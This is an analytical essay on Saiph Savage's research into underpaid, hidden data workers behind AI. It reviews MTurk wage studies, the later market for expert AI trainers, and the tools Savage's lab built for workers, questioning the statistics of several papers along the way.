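# Saiph Savage on the Hidden Workers Behind AI

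## What does Saiph Savage argue, and does AI still depend on data workers?

Saiph Savage is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, where she directs the Civic A.I. Lab. She studies data workers, the people whom companies and researchers pay to prepare, label or check the data and outputs of AI systems. She argues that AI products depend on these workers, that users never see them, and that they often earn less than the minimum wage. *Unveiling AI-Driven Collective Action for a Worker Centric Future* (Savage, 2024) lists her earlier jobs at Intel Labs and Microsoft's search engine Bing, and her work as a "crowd research worker" at Stanford. The Stanford project designed a worker-controlled online marketplace for small tasks.

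Data work exists because most machine learning systems learn from examples. A model that has to recognize pedestrians needs thousands of pictures in which someone has marked the pedestrians, and training adjusts the model until its answers match those marks. For years, companies and researchers paid for much of this marking as crowd work, which consists of small online tasks that anyone who qualifies can take on, usually for a fixed price per task.

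Savage took most of her measurements on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which was the best-known marketplace for crowd work. Amazon launched it in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player inside. Jeff Bezos called it "artificial artificial intelligence". According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the company closed MTurk permanently on September 30, 2026.

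Amazon's *FAQs* from before the closure describe how tasks were posted, completed, and paid for. A requester, the company or researcher who wanted the work done, wrote the instructions, set a reward and a time limit, and posted the task. Workers saw a list of the tasks they qualified for. When a worker accepted one, a timer started, and if it ran out, the task went back on the list. Once the worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it, and the worker was paid only on approval. Amazon took no part in that decision. Workers could dispute a rejection by writing to the requester, though Amazon warned that some requesters did not check their messages every day. Submitted work became the requester's property, and Amazon listed no exception for rejected work. Because workers were paid by the task, they earned nothing for time spent looking for tasks or disputing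 rejections.

### The argument

In December 2020, Savage presented her case to the people who buy this work in an invited talk at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Will Douglas Heaven interviewed her the day before for MIT Technology Review's *AI Needs to Face Up to Its Invisible-Worker Problem* (2020), and the interview is the clearest short statement of her position.

Savage's argument starts with what the workers do. They label images for machine learning models, and in Savage's view self-driving cars exist partly because people labeled images of streets. Workers also transcribe what people say to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to improve its speech recognition. Savage had just met crowd workers in rural West Virginia whom Amazon was hiring to read dialogue aloud so that Alexa could learn how people in the region talk. Other workers flag websites that contain hate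 speech or sexual material involving children, which keeps them out of image searches on Google and Bing.

The workers behind AI products are "often invisible to consumers", Savage wrote in the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *A Future of Work for the Invisible Workers in A.I.* Savage found that workers on MTurk earned about $2 an hour. The work also does not help them get other jobs, because it builds no skills that an employer would recognize. Many workers left MTurk off their résumés, Savage found, since most employers would not have known what it was. Heaven cites an estimate that more than a million people in the United States earned money on such platforms each month, and that around 250,000 of them got at least three-quarters of their income there.

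Savage told Heaven that AI researchers are "powering their research with the labor of these workers", so anyone who thinks about the future of AI ought to think about the future of work as well. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2020 invited talks round-up* (2021) reports that a data worker joined the question session after the talk and described classifying videos, verifying websites and writing code to train robots.

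The weakest step in Savage's argument is the link between invisibility and low pay. In the NeurIPS abstract she treats invisibility as part of the reason for the low pay, but she does not explain how consumers' ignorance would push wages down. She gives a better explanation in the interview. Asked whether companies and researchers underpay on purpose, Savage said no. They underestimate how long a task will take, and often "they simply haven't thought about the other side of the transaction at all." A researcher who sees a web form and a column of answers can easily forget that somebody spent eleven minutes on a task priced for four. If that is the main cause, showing requesters how long tasks take would help more than telling the public about data workers.

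Savage's answer about deliberate underpayment is also one of several signs that she is a reformer. She called crowd work "a really good idea" because it lets companies easily add an outside workforce. She would like people to stop presenting crowd workers only as victims of horrible jobs. Two workers she knew called themselves tech workers, and she agreed that crowd work is "just another tech job."

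Savage's later appearances mix the same praise and complaint. In *A Future of Work for the Invisible Workers in AI*, a January 2021 episode of the TWIML AI podcast, Savage discussed workers' lack of economic power and the emotional trauma that can come with the work. In *How AI Can Help Displaced Workers with Saiph Savage*, Foskett summarizes a more positive podcast conversation. According to the summary, the platforms are too opaque for outsiders to judge without an audit, but many workers like the flexibility and work-life balance, and the jobs can lead to a digital career.

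Others who share Savage's facts draw harsher conclusions. *Ghost Work*, by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, gave the subject its most familiar name and describes the people behind services that look automatic. Karen Hao, who interviewed Gray about the book for MIT Technology Review, lists content moderators behind Facebook's filters, transcribers behind Alexa, and human callers who sometimes stood in for Google's automated phone assistant. In that interview, *The AI gig economy is coming for you*, Gray saw no version of on-demand work in which people move up to stable full-time jobs, and called the trend "the dismantlement of employment". Savage's own finding about résumés fits Gray's pessimism better than it fits the idea of data work as a stepping stone, because a job that workers can't mention to the next employer does little to help them advance.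 Savage's proposals for career ladders are an attempt to add the routes to better jobs that the platforms left out.

Krystal Kauffman, who depended on MTurk for a full-time income after an illness and later organized its workers, also rejects the gentler reading. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes a business built on exploitation and denies having had any meaningful choice about the pay. Savage and Kauffman could both be right, because individual requesters can underpay through carelessness while the marketplace's owner, who has seen the complaints for years, leaves the rules unchanged.

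### Two meanings of "invisible"

Savage uses the word "invisible" for two different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

At EmTech Digital, a 2021 conference, Savage said that the people who label images or flag violent content are usually hidden from the end user, according to Brown's *The hidden work created by artificial intelligence programs*. Contracts can help keep these workers hidden. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, a study of data workers in Latin America, describes agreements that limit what workers may say in public. A Venezuelan worker told Mushro that acquaintances were always surprised to hear that such a job existed. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, partly blame the press, which they say alternates between presenting AI as a coming crisis and as a savior, and rarely discusses the people the technology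 learns from.

The other is unpaid work, which may be done by workers everyone knows about. Savage told Heaven that she measures the time workers spend searching for tasks or writing to an employer, which a salaried person would be paid to do. At EmTech she called this a separate risk, "the amount of invisible labor that we're forcing workers to do."

The meaning of "invisible labor" varies, even in Savage's own writing. In the NeurIPS abstract it means the hidden worker's whole job, including paid tasks, as it does in the title of a podcast from the same period, SOUR's *The Invisible Labor Behind AI ft. Saiph Savage* (2021). The difference matters because hiding workers and not paying them for some of their work are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. A company could credit every labeler by name without paying for the hour each spent looking for work, or pay for that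 hour and still require them all to keep silent. Below, "invisible worker" means a person whose work is hidden from the public, and "invisible labor" means only the unpaid work, such as looking for tasks.

### Does the dependence still hold?

Savage made this argument in 2020 about work on Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace that has since closed, and that kind of work has become less important. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, Amazon tried in 2018 to recast MTurk as a tool for labeling AI training data. Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July 2026 and announced the shutdown in August. It gave no specific reason, but TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* notes that AI systems had by then taken over some of the simple data tasks that people once did on the platform. A reader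 could fairly conclude that AI no longer depends on these workers.

AI companies still spend a great deal on data work, but the kind of work they buy has changed. The new workers are often called AI tutors or trainers. Some hold graduate degrees in subjects from physics to comparative literature, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, and they correct a chatbot's errors and rework its answers. Tara Milutis, in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), adds lawyers, investment bankers, programmers and journalists, whom firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit for AI developers. In 2020 a data worker typically checked whether a picture contained a bicycle, whereas one today may check whether a legal argument is sound or find the error in a long piece of code.

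Milutis reports rates of $150 an hour and beyond for this work, and the headline figure in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is higher still. That column gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $10 billion for Mercor, a San Francisco company founded only in 2023. By November Mercor's valuation had doubled. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced $750 million in new funding at $20 billion. (Brendan Foody is Mercor's chief executive.)

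Mercor's finances give the best view of how much of this money reaches people. The Information, a technology news site, obtained a financial document from the company, and 茄子 (2026) summarizes its report in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Lora Kelley, in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reports that Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 people. The two reports roughly agree, since Mercor's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

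The daily sum averages about $133 per contractor, though, which is less than an hour's pay at $150 an hour. So either most contractors work very little on a given day or most earn much less than the advertised rates, and the published figures don't show which. Milutis finds that even the elite workers have insecure jobs and are easy to replace.

The expert market only partly supports Savage's argument. It is strong evidence that the leading laboratories still depend on human judgment, since they would be unlikely to spend so much on it otherwise. But the workers Savage described in 2020 were not lawyers earning $150 an hour, and they have no obvious place in the new market. Kauffman insists that the labor of former MTurk workers "is still needed", but doesn't show who now buys it. Mushro describes platforms that reserve the better-paid tasks for people with prior credentials or company connections,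 which shuts out most of the women in the trade.

Meanwhile, AI developers have found ways to use fewer human labels. With synthetic data, a strong model writes the training examples. With AI feedback, a model instead of a person judges which of two answers is better, usually against a set of written principles. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or code that must pass a test, no person needs to grade the model's attempts. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training shifts the model toward whatever worked.

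Mushro thinks this last kind of method has already hurt ordinary data workers. Mushro says the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that developers could train a model on small, high-quality datasets with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and that low-skilled work has since become scarce. This is plausible, and Mushro, who is also affiliated with the data company Sapien AI, sees some of the industry from the inside. But the study cannot establish it, because Mushro surveyed 30 people, recruited partly through one another, about their working conditions and did not measure how much labeling the industry buys.

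The actions of companies that sell human expertise are better evidence. In July 2026 Mercor, whose business is renting out experts, bought Deeptune, a start-up that *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) describes as an AI-training company. Deeptune designs simulated software environments in which a model can practice a task and learn from the outcome. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain settings, so Mercor may have bought a substitute for the experts it rents out.

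People still have to build the environment, choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. They also write the principles behind AI feedback, and the strong model that generates synthetic data learned from human writing. But a labeler who marked a picture gave a model one example, whereas an expert who writes one good automatic test can use it to grade thousands of attempts. AI can therefore continue to need people even as each advance takes fewer paid hours. We can't tell from Mercor's spending whether this is happening, because the same $4 million could buy many low-paid hours or a few highly paid ones.

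Antonio Casilli, a professor at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris who wrote *Waiting for Robots*, holds that AI will always depend on human labor. In Soziopolis' *The more AI progresses, the greater the need for human labor* (2024), he divides the work into training AI, checking it, and imitating it, which means secretly doing a job that a company advertises as done by an algorithm. Checking is the strongest support for his claim that the dependence is permanent. When someone asks a voice assistant about the weather in Lyon with a washing machine running, or in an accent the system handles badly, a worker has to verify that the system interpreted the request correctly. New speakers and new noises keep arriving, so the checking would never be finished. After interviewing Casilli, Arets concludes in *The myth of automation* that AI "is and will remain dependent on human labour." Tribune's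 *How Artificial Intelligence Depends on Low-Paid Workers* (2021) quotes Gray making a related point, that the wish to eliminate human work keeps creating new tasks for humans.

Mercor's Foody unexpectedly agrees with Casilli. He writes that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable, which is nearly the title of Casilli's interview, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Mercor sells expertise.

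The record since 2020 supports a weaker claim than either of them makes. New tasks appeared as old ones were automated, and spending rose steeply, at least on expert work. But this pattern is only a few years old and could stop. In a passage excerpted by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza grants that the number of people in data work may keep rising, but expects each gig to last only until machines can mimic it. Dzieza points out that people take years to become expert in anything, and "sooner or later, they're going to run out of skills to sell." Casilli's argument assumes that there will always be more tasks that people can do and models cannot. Nobody has shown this, and it becomes a little harder to assume each time a paid task is automated.

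Savage has recently made a broader, similarly optimistic claim. In *How freelance workers can turn AI from a job threat into a job asset*, Millar interviewed her about a guidebook for freelancers and asked why she does not expect AI to replace independent workers. Savage replied that AI creates new types of jobs, and gave the example of designers, whom companies still need because AI-produced interfaces contain many errors. That may well be true for now, but those designers are correcting a product for a client, and few of them are data workers in the 2020 sense. The example also has Dzieza's problem, since the job lasts only as long as the errors do.

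## How little are the workers paid, and how is it known?

Savage's figure of about $2 an hour comes from a study of MTurk that she co-wrote, *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017). The study used records from a browser plugin that workers could choose to install to see how much each task paid per hour. The plugin logged the reward for each task, when the worker accepted the task, and when they submitted or returned it. Between September 2014 and January 2017 it recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, with most of the activity in 2016.

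The median worker earned $1.77 an hour by the main method of counting, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. Requesters paid by the task, so any hourly wage on MTurk depends on what counts as working time. Eight Democratic members of Congress later cited the $1.77 figure in a letter to AI companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

### What counts as an hour of work

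The simplest way to estimate a worker's wage is to divide the reward for each task by the time between accepting and submitting it. But workers often accepted several tasks at once, so that nobody else could take them, and then did them one by one. This method counts the same minutes several times, which makes the wage look too low. It also ignores the time between submitting one task and accepting the next, when the worker may be searching for work, which makes the wage look too high.

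Hara and colleagues therefore tried two other methods. In one, they merged overlapping tasks into a single block of time. In the other, they also joined tasks less than a minute apart, so that short gaps counted as work. Under all three methods, a task the worker gave back earned nothing.

| How Hara and colleagues counted time | Median per worker | Mean per worker | Median per task or block | Mean per task or block |
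|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task timed separately | $1.77 | $3.13 | $2.54 | $5.66 |
| Overlapping tasks merged | $2.11 | $3.48 | $3.18 | $6.19 |
| Overlaps merged, short gaps included | $1.99 | $3.32 | $1.77 | $4.80 |

The median worker's wage stays close to $2 whichever method is used. Averaging over tasks instead of workers makes a much bigger difference, and the paper's introduction mixes the two. According to the introduction, ignoring unpaid work would raise the median wage from $1.77 to $3.18, but $1.77 is a wage per worker and $3.18 is a wage per block of tasks. The comparable per-worker figure rises only from $1.99 with the short gaps to $2.11 without them.

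Most of the unpaid time in these records went into tasks that workers started and then returned. These tasks made up 13% of the total but took 45,778 of the 143,981 hours, or almost a third. The plugin did not record why workers gave up, though the instructions may have been unclear or the page broken. I would not rely heavily on the total hours. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean was over six minutes, so a small number of very long tasks account for most of the time. The plugin also did not track mouse or keyboard activity, so it could not distinguish a worker struggling with a bad form from one who had stepped away.

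Workers lost far less time to rejected tasks, which took up 0.7% of the time spent on tasks whose outcome Hara and colleagues knew. This may be partly because workers returned tasks they were unsure about to protect their approval rate, which many requesters used to screen applicants.

The same study found that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour, far more than the typical wage of $2. The requester average is higher partly because it counts every requester once, however much work they posted. In the data, 3,667 requesters posted a single task each, while one posted 405,709. A few very high payers also pulled the average up, and the median requester paid $4.57. Workers spent much of their time on large batches of work such as transcribing images, which paid a median of $1.13 an hour, whereas evaluating videos paid $10.30.

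Savage says requesters underpay because they haven't thought about the worker's side. That is plausible for the median requester, who posted six tasks, but less plausible for a business that buys transcription by the hundred thousand, since it has strong reason to find out how long one task takes.

### Paid and unpaid minutes

Toxtli, Suri and Savage measured unpaid time more directly in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021). They recruited 100 workers, 41 in the United States and 45 in India, and logged a week of their work, a total of 40,903 tasks.

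Their plugin tracked which MTurk page a worker had open and whether the worker was typing, scrolling or moving the mouse. Active time on a task counted as paid work, unless the worker returned the task or it expired before submission. That time counted as invisible labor, as did active time on the search page, a requester's profile, the message form or the earnings page. The plugin also checked the worker's queue of accepted tasks every 30 seconds, which helped it track people who worked on outside websites or on several tasks at once.

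Toxtli and colleagues deliberately kept the estimate low. Researchers disagree about whether reading instructions and taking breaks belong to paid work, so they detected both but counted them as neither paid nor unpaid. They wrote that they wanted to avoid being labeled "exaggerated activists". The plugin also recorded activity only on MTurk's pages, so the estimate left out any time workers spent on forums comparing requesters.

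Payments were the category with the highest median time, at 13 minutes a day. The category includes checking earnings, which almost all workers did, and working on tasks that timed out, which happened to 37% of them. Work on tasks that timed out took more time than any other single activity, with a median of 4.5 minutes a day. The workers who lost the most time this way had usually reserved many tasks and didn't get to them all before the deadlines.

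Hypervigilance, the paper's term for searching for tasks and watching requesters' pages for new ones, came second, with a median of 11 minutes. It had the highest mean, at 28 minutes compared with 14 for payments, because some workers cycled through many requesters' profiles, apparently waiting for something to appear. Workers spent a median of 6 minutes trying to work out what requesters wanted.

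The main finding is that invisible labor took 33% of workers' time and lowered their median wage from $3.76 an hour to $2.83. These figures don't quite match if the 33% is a share of all working time. If a worker earns W for each hour of paid work and spends P hours on paid work and U hours on unpaid work, the effective hourly wage is W ÷ (1 + U/P). Dividing $3.76 by 1.33 gives $2.83, so the drop corresponds to unpaid time equal to a third of paid time, or a quarter of all time. If unpaid work took 33% of all time, the wage would fall to about $2.52.

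The results section shows that the 33% is a share of total time: the median worker spent 67 minutes a day on paid tasks and 33 on invisible labor, out of 100 in all. The wage figures aren't necessarily wrong, because both are medians across workers, and the worker with the median wage need not be the one with the median time. Still, dividing the other wage by 1.33 gives exactly $2.83, so there may be a mistake, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

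Other numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile. Median daily earnings were $8.07, which over 67 minutes comes to $7.23 an hour, nearly twice the reported median wage. Dividing one median by another need not give the median wage, but the gap is big and the paper doesn't explain it. For timed-out tasks, the paper reports a mean of 32.3 minutes, a median of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which is impossible because a mean never lies more than one standard deviation from the median. I would trust the broad finding that unpaid work took between a quarter and a third of these workers' time, and treat the finer breakdown as rough.

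A separate estimate points to the lower end of that range. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of crowd workers by Janine Berg for the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Berg found 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour. That is 18 minutes out of 78, or 23% of working time, and it would reduce an hourly wage of $3.76 to $2.89. The agreement is reassuring because Berg asked workers about their time, whereas Toxtli and colleagues logged it. But self-reports can be inaccurate. The workers in the plugin study guessed beforehand that they spent two hours a day on invisible labor, several times what the plugin recorded.

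### The case that pay was better

Neither group of workers was a random sample. People who install a plugin that shows hourly pay may be unusually worried about their pay or good at finding well-paid tasks. Hara and colleagues suspected that the most experienced workers didn't need it. Many of the people they tracked barely used MTurk. The median worker worked about six hours in total while the plugin ran and earned $11.90. Beginners are slow, so they may have lowered the median hourly wage.

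Light users don't explain the low median wage. The average worker in the study earned $95.96 over 54 hours, or $1.78 an hour. This average weights workers by their hours, so it mostly reflects heavy users, and it is almost the same as the median. Counting overlapping tasks only once raises it to about $2.60.

*Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* by Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) poses the most serious challenge. They all worked for CloudResearch, which helps researchers run studies on MTurk, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. Unlike earlier researchers, they had a nearly complete list of American MTurk workers. They drew random samples from it, balanced by experience, and surveyed 4,094 people in December 2019 and March 2020.

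The survey respondents mostly didn't resemble the workers in Savage's talks. About 56% described MTurk as "paid leisure", 37% as part-time work and fewer than 8% as a full-time job. Some 69% spent the money on non-essentials. Nine in ten were satisfied with the level of stress, and respondents rated requesters as fairer than employers elsewhere. On average, they said another job would have to pay $26 an hour for them to give up MTurk for it.

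They were less happy about their pay. About 60% were satisfied with their earnings, compared with 78% of Americans in general, and 65% felt underpaid, compared with 43%.

Moss and colleagues asked how much a person *can* earn on MTurk. The median answer was about $6.50 an hour and the mean was $10.41. They conceded that this wording might push answers upward, so they also calculated pay from 26 million completed assignments in their company's database. Mean hourly pay rose from $5.48 in late 2015 to $6.85 at the end of 2019. On this basis, they called the $2 figure an outlier.

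The $5.48 appears to be an average over tasks. The corresponding number in Hara and colleagues' data, from roughly the same period, is $5.66, so the two databases nearly agree when the same average is calculated from both. The disagreement is over which average describes a worker's pay, and Hara and colleagues chose the better one. An average over tasks gives quick, well-paid tasks far too much weight. If someone spends one minute on a task that pays at a rate of $30 an hour and 59 minutes on a task that pays at $2 an hour, the average of the two rates is $16, but the worker has earned only $2.47 by the end of the hour.

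The database also covers only studies that ran through CloudResearch, and surveys tended to pay better than transcription. It counts only time spent on the task. Adding Berg's 18 unpaid minutes per paid hour lowers the hourly wage from $6.85 to about $5.27. Even the uncorrected figure, which comes from the platform's defenders, is below the federal minimum wage.

Pay may well have improved after 2016, and Americans probably earned more than the mixed group that Toxtli and colleagues followed. The survey does weaken the case that MTurk workers are mostly desperate, but it gave each worker equal weight, however much work they did. More than a third of the sample had completed fewer than 100 tasks, while a few heavy users can do a large share of a platform's work. In Hara and colleagues' data, the mean number of tasks per worker was ten times the median.

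Estimates of how many people depended on the income also vary. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites a Pew Research survey in which a quarter of workers got all or most of their income from MTurk. In Moss and colleagues' sample, one in five used the money for essential expenses, and about one in seven said health problems made it hard to work elsewhere. Moss and colleagues find the last figure reassuring because 26% of Americans have a disability. But many people with disabilities can hold ordinary jobs, so the comparison is not very informative. One in seven of the roughly 100,000 Americans who used MTurk each year is about 14,000 people. Kauffman, who belonged to this group, recalls that the work was pitched to caregivers, single parents and people with disabilities.

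### Pay since MTurk

MTurk has closed, so Savage's two wage studies are now historical and do not show current pay for AI work. Amazon will keep workers' transaction histories available until January 28, 2027.

The best recent figures for the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The report, released in September 2025, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Many data workers are employees of contractors to large technology companies, and one of those interviewed rates the quality of Google's search results.

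Their median wage was $15 an hour, about twice the federal minimum and several times what either plugin study found. But they were paid for a median of only 29 hours a week, which the report converts to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

Many workers at contractors still wait for tasks without pay, as workers on MTurk do. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits eight unpaid hours earns an average of $11.76 an hour. That is a poor wage in most of the United States, but it is above the federal minimum, so the claim that data workers earn less than the minimum wage does not apply to this group. The union has as clear an interest in the result as CloudResearch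 had, and 160 respondents are too few to represent the whole industry.

Task-based platforms can still pay far less. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes Outlier, one of the companies that now recruit skilled people to train chatbots. Workers in several countries said the company mostly did not pay for training and meetings. Counting all their unpaid work, a language specialist in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour, and a worker in the United States less than $5. These are individual estimates, but they are far below the rates recruiters advertise to experts.

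The evidence from Kenya comes from journalism and testimony. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Sama, a San Francisco contractor, paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI, as Stanford Social Innovation Review recounts. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a workforce that often earns "just a few dollars a day". Koebler met Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job posing as an AI companion and exchanging sexual messages with strangers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and his marriage suffered. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care.

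"A few dollars a day" is not a measured wage. It would be well under a dollar an hour over an eight-hour day, but Koebler doesn't say how many hours the typical labeler works. Pay in Nairobi should also be compared with local wages and prices rather than the US minimum wage. A local comparison is available for the Philippines. According to SOMO, a Dutch research organization that monitors multinational companies, the news site Equal Times found in 2025 that people labeling data there for Google's self-driving cars reported earning less than the Philippine legal minimum.

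None of these newer figures comes from logged working time. Toxtli and colleagues designed their plugin so others could adapt it to other platforms by changing the list of pages that count as paid or unpaid. A week of such records from Outlier or a Kenyan contractor would be more useful than continuing to quote $2 an hour.

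## What does Savage want changed, and do the remedies work?

Savage wants workers to keep such records themselves. Civic A.I. Lab's *Empowering Workers through AI* describes a version of the plugin for drivers, couriers and online workers. It would log the time they spend searching, waiting and dealing with ratings, then recalculate their hourly pay with that time included. Workers could export the results and use them in bargaining.

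Savage's proposals aim for fair wages, transparency and worker-centered design. A fair wage, in her view, covers all the time a job takes. Northeastern University's *How do we protect workers’ rights in the age of AI?* gives her example of a rideshare driver who isn't paid for driving to a pickup point or for waiting five minutes at the curb. Transparency means workers can see their own data and outsiders can audit the platforms. With the data, workers could tell whether a missing payment was a one-off error or part of a pattern.

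Worker-centered design means building tools with workers, for goals the workers set. Savage's proposals of this kind include ways to share advice, career ladders, micro-internships (short work placements) and marketplaces that workers run. In 2020, she and Carlos Toxtli described Meta-gig, a system for creating marketplaces. A worker-run marketplace could have fairer rules than MTurk's, but it would still have to attract requesters who could buy the same work more cheaply elsewhere.

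### Helping one worker earn more

Before accepting a task on MTurk, a worker could see the reward but not how long the task would take. In *TurkScanner* (2019), Saito, Chiang and colleagues tried to predict the time. They collected 9,155 records of submitted tasks from 84 workers over ten days in October 2018, and after each task they asked the worker which of several timings was most accurate. They trained a model on 148 features of the task, the worker and the requester, such as the number of words on the page and the requester's ratings. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Dividing the reward by the predicted time gives an estimated hourly wage, even for a task that nobody has done yet.

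For 69.6% of the tasks, the prediction was within 75% of the true working time, which is a loose standard. Suppose a task pays 40 cents and takes four minutes, or $6 an hour. Any prediction from one minute to seven would count as a success, and the worker would see an hourly wage between $3.43 and $24. Saito and colleagues also report that 84.3% of predictions were within 100% of the true time, but a model that always predicted zero seconds would meet that standard for every task.

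The model did worst on the best-paid tasks, underestimating the hourly wage for many that paid more than about $15 an hour. These were often surveys on outside websites, so the MTurk page had little information for the model to use. Saito and colleagues did not test whether TurkScanner raised anyone's earnings. They suggested showing its estimates to requesters before they post a task, which fits Savage's view that requesters underpay because they misjudge how long tasks take.

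Workers already had some help choosing tasks. Turkopticon and TurkerView, two browser add-ons, let them rate requesters and read each other's ratings. Savage, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Becoming the Super Turker*, argued that novices didn't know how to use this information. They surveyed 100 "Super Turkers", experienced workers who earned more than the minimum wage, and kept the 68 who passed the attention checks. From the answers they computed a simple rule that many of these workers shared:

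- Work only for requesters who pay more than $8.29 an hour according to TurkerView.
- If TurkerView has no figure, require a Turkopticon fairness score above 3.69 out of 5.
- If neither site has a rating, take only tasks that pay more than 23 cents.

The rule did pick out better-paying tasks. In a field experiment with 100 novices, tasks that met it paid a median of $7.04 an hour, compared with $3.27 for the rest. They took longer to find, but they still paid more when search time was counted as work, at $4.12 an hour compared with $2.13.

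The evidence that it raised workers' pay is much weaker. Savage and colleagues randomly assigned the novices to two groups and tracked them for six days. For six more days, they asked one group to follow the rule and paid a ten-cent bonus for each task chosen that way. The wage figures exclude these bonuses. Median pay among those who followed the rule fell from $2.16 an hour to $1.93, while in the control group it fell further, from $1.55 to $1.19. The mean among the rule-followers rose from $1.95 to $2.20, but the change in that group's pay was not statistically significant.

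The groups were also no longer random by then. Half the novices had removed the tracking plugin before the second stage. Savage and colleagues then excluded 12 people who had ignored the rule and seven in the control group who had followed it without being told to. They therefore compared novices willing to take advice with novices who had not found the rule for themselves. They report 21 people in the first group and 11 in the second, though their exclusions leave 19 in the first.

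Savage and colleagues suggest that some novices ignored the rule because it came from a requester and looked like part of a paid task. They expected advice from fellow workers to be better received, and Savage had already helped build a peer-coaching system called Crowd Coach.

Better delivery would not fix a shortage of tasks, though. In the second stage, the control group took a median of 131 seconds to find a task that met the rule, up from 46 seconds among all novices in the first. Savage and colleagues concluded that MTurk probably had fewer tasks for novices that week.

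If well-paid tasks are scarce and somebody would have done them anyway, advice changes who gets them without creating any more. A novice who earns more by following the rule then does so at another worker's expense, and the more people follow it, the longer they all spend searching. Workers could refuse the bad tasks together, but they would lose income unless requesters raised prices. Savage and colleagues note that 10% of requesters posted almost 99% of the tasks and did not have to negotiate. A rule passed from worker to worker gives those requesters little reason to start negotiating.

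### The 250% claim

The lab's most striking result is that adapting a tool to how workers organize their time "can boost earnings by over 250%" in one group (Toxtli, Curtis and Savage, 2024). The paper, *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers*, draws on a theory that divides people into "monochronic" workers, who prefer to do one thing at a time on a schedule, and "polychronic" workers, who prefer to juggle several.

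Their browser plugin, CultureFit, recommended tasks on Toloka, another crowd work platform. Monochronic workers got alerts only while they were on Toloka and between tasks. Polychronic workers also got them while using other sites or programs, and received alerts about messages and social media. Toxtli and colleagues recruited 126 workers, of whom 55, from 24 countries, stayed for the full two weeks. A questionnaire about multitasking determined each worker's type. The first week was a baseline, and some workers received CultureFit in the second.

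| Group in Toxtli and colleagues' experiment | Workers | Median hourly pay, week 1 | Median hourly pay, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polychronic, with CultureFit | 17 | $0.19 | $0.68 |
| Polychronic, without it | 15 | $0.39 | $1.04 |
| Monochronic, with CultureFit | 12 | $0.34 | $0.39 |
| Monochronic, without it | 11 | $0.62 | $0.69 |

The 258% increase was from 19 cents an hour to 68 cents among 17 people, though the paper's table puts the starting point at 16 cents. Polychronic workers without the tool gained more in cents and finished with higher pay. Mean pay for those with the tool barely rose, from $1.27 to $1.31.

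Toxtli and colleagues relied on the rise being statistically significant with the tool but not without it. That doesn't show that the two rises differed, and they report no direct test of the difference. Median pay in the polychronic control group rose to about 2.7 times its starting level without the tool. If the other group's pay would have risen as much without CultureFit, the tool added roughly a third on top of that, and with so few people even this difference could be due to chance.

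The experiment also can't show that culture affected the results, because the control groups received no alerts. Any tool that saved people from checking Toloka might have worked just as well. A better test would have given some polychronic workers the monochronic version.

### From earning more to acting together

Savage has since put more emphasis on collective action. In a 2024 talk at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, she argued that collective action can improve conditions on platforms but remains rare, partly because workers lack tools for it. She presented three such tools. GigSousveillance lets workers collect data about their own jobs, GigSense helps them identify shared problems and propose solutions, and GigAction guides them in carrying out those solutions.

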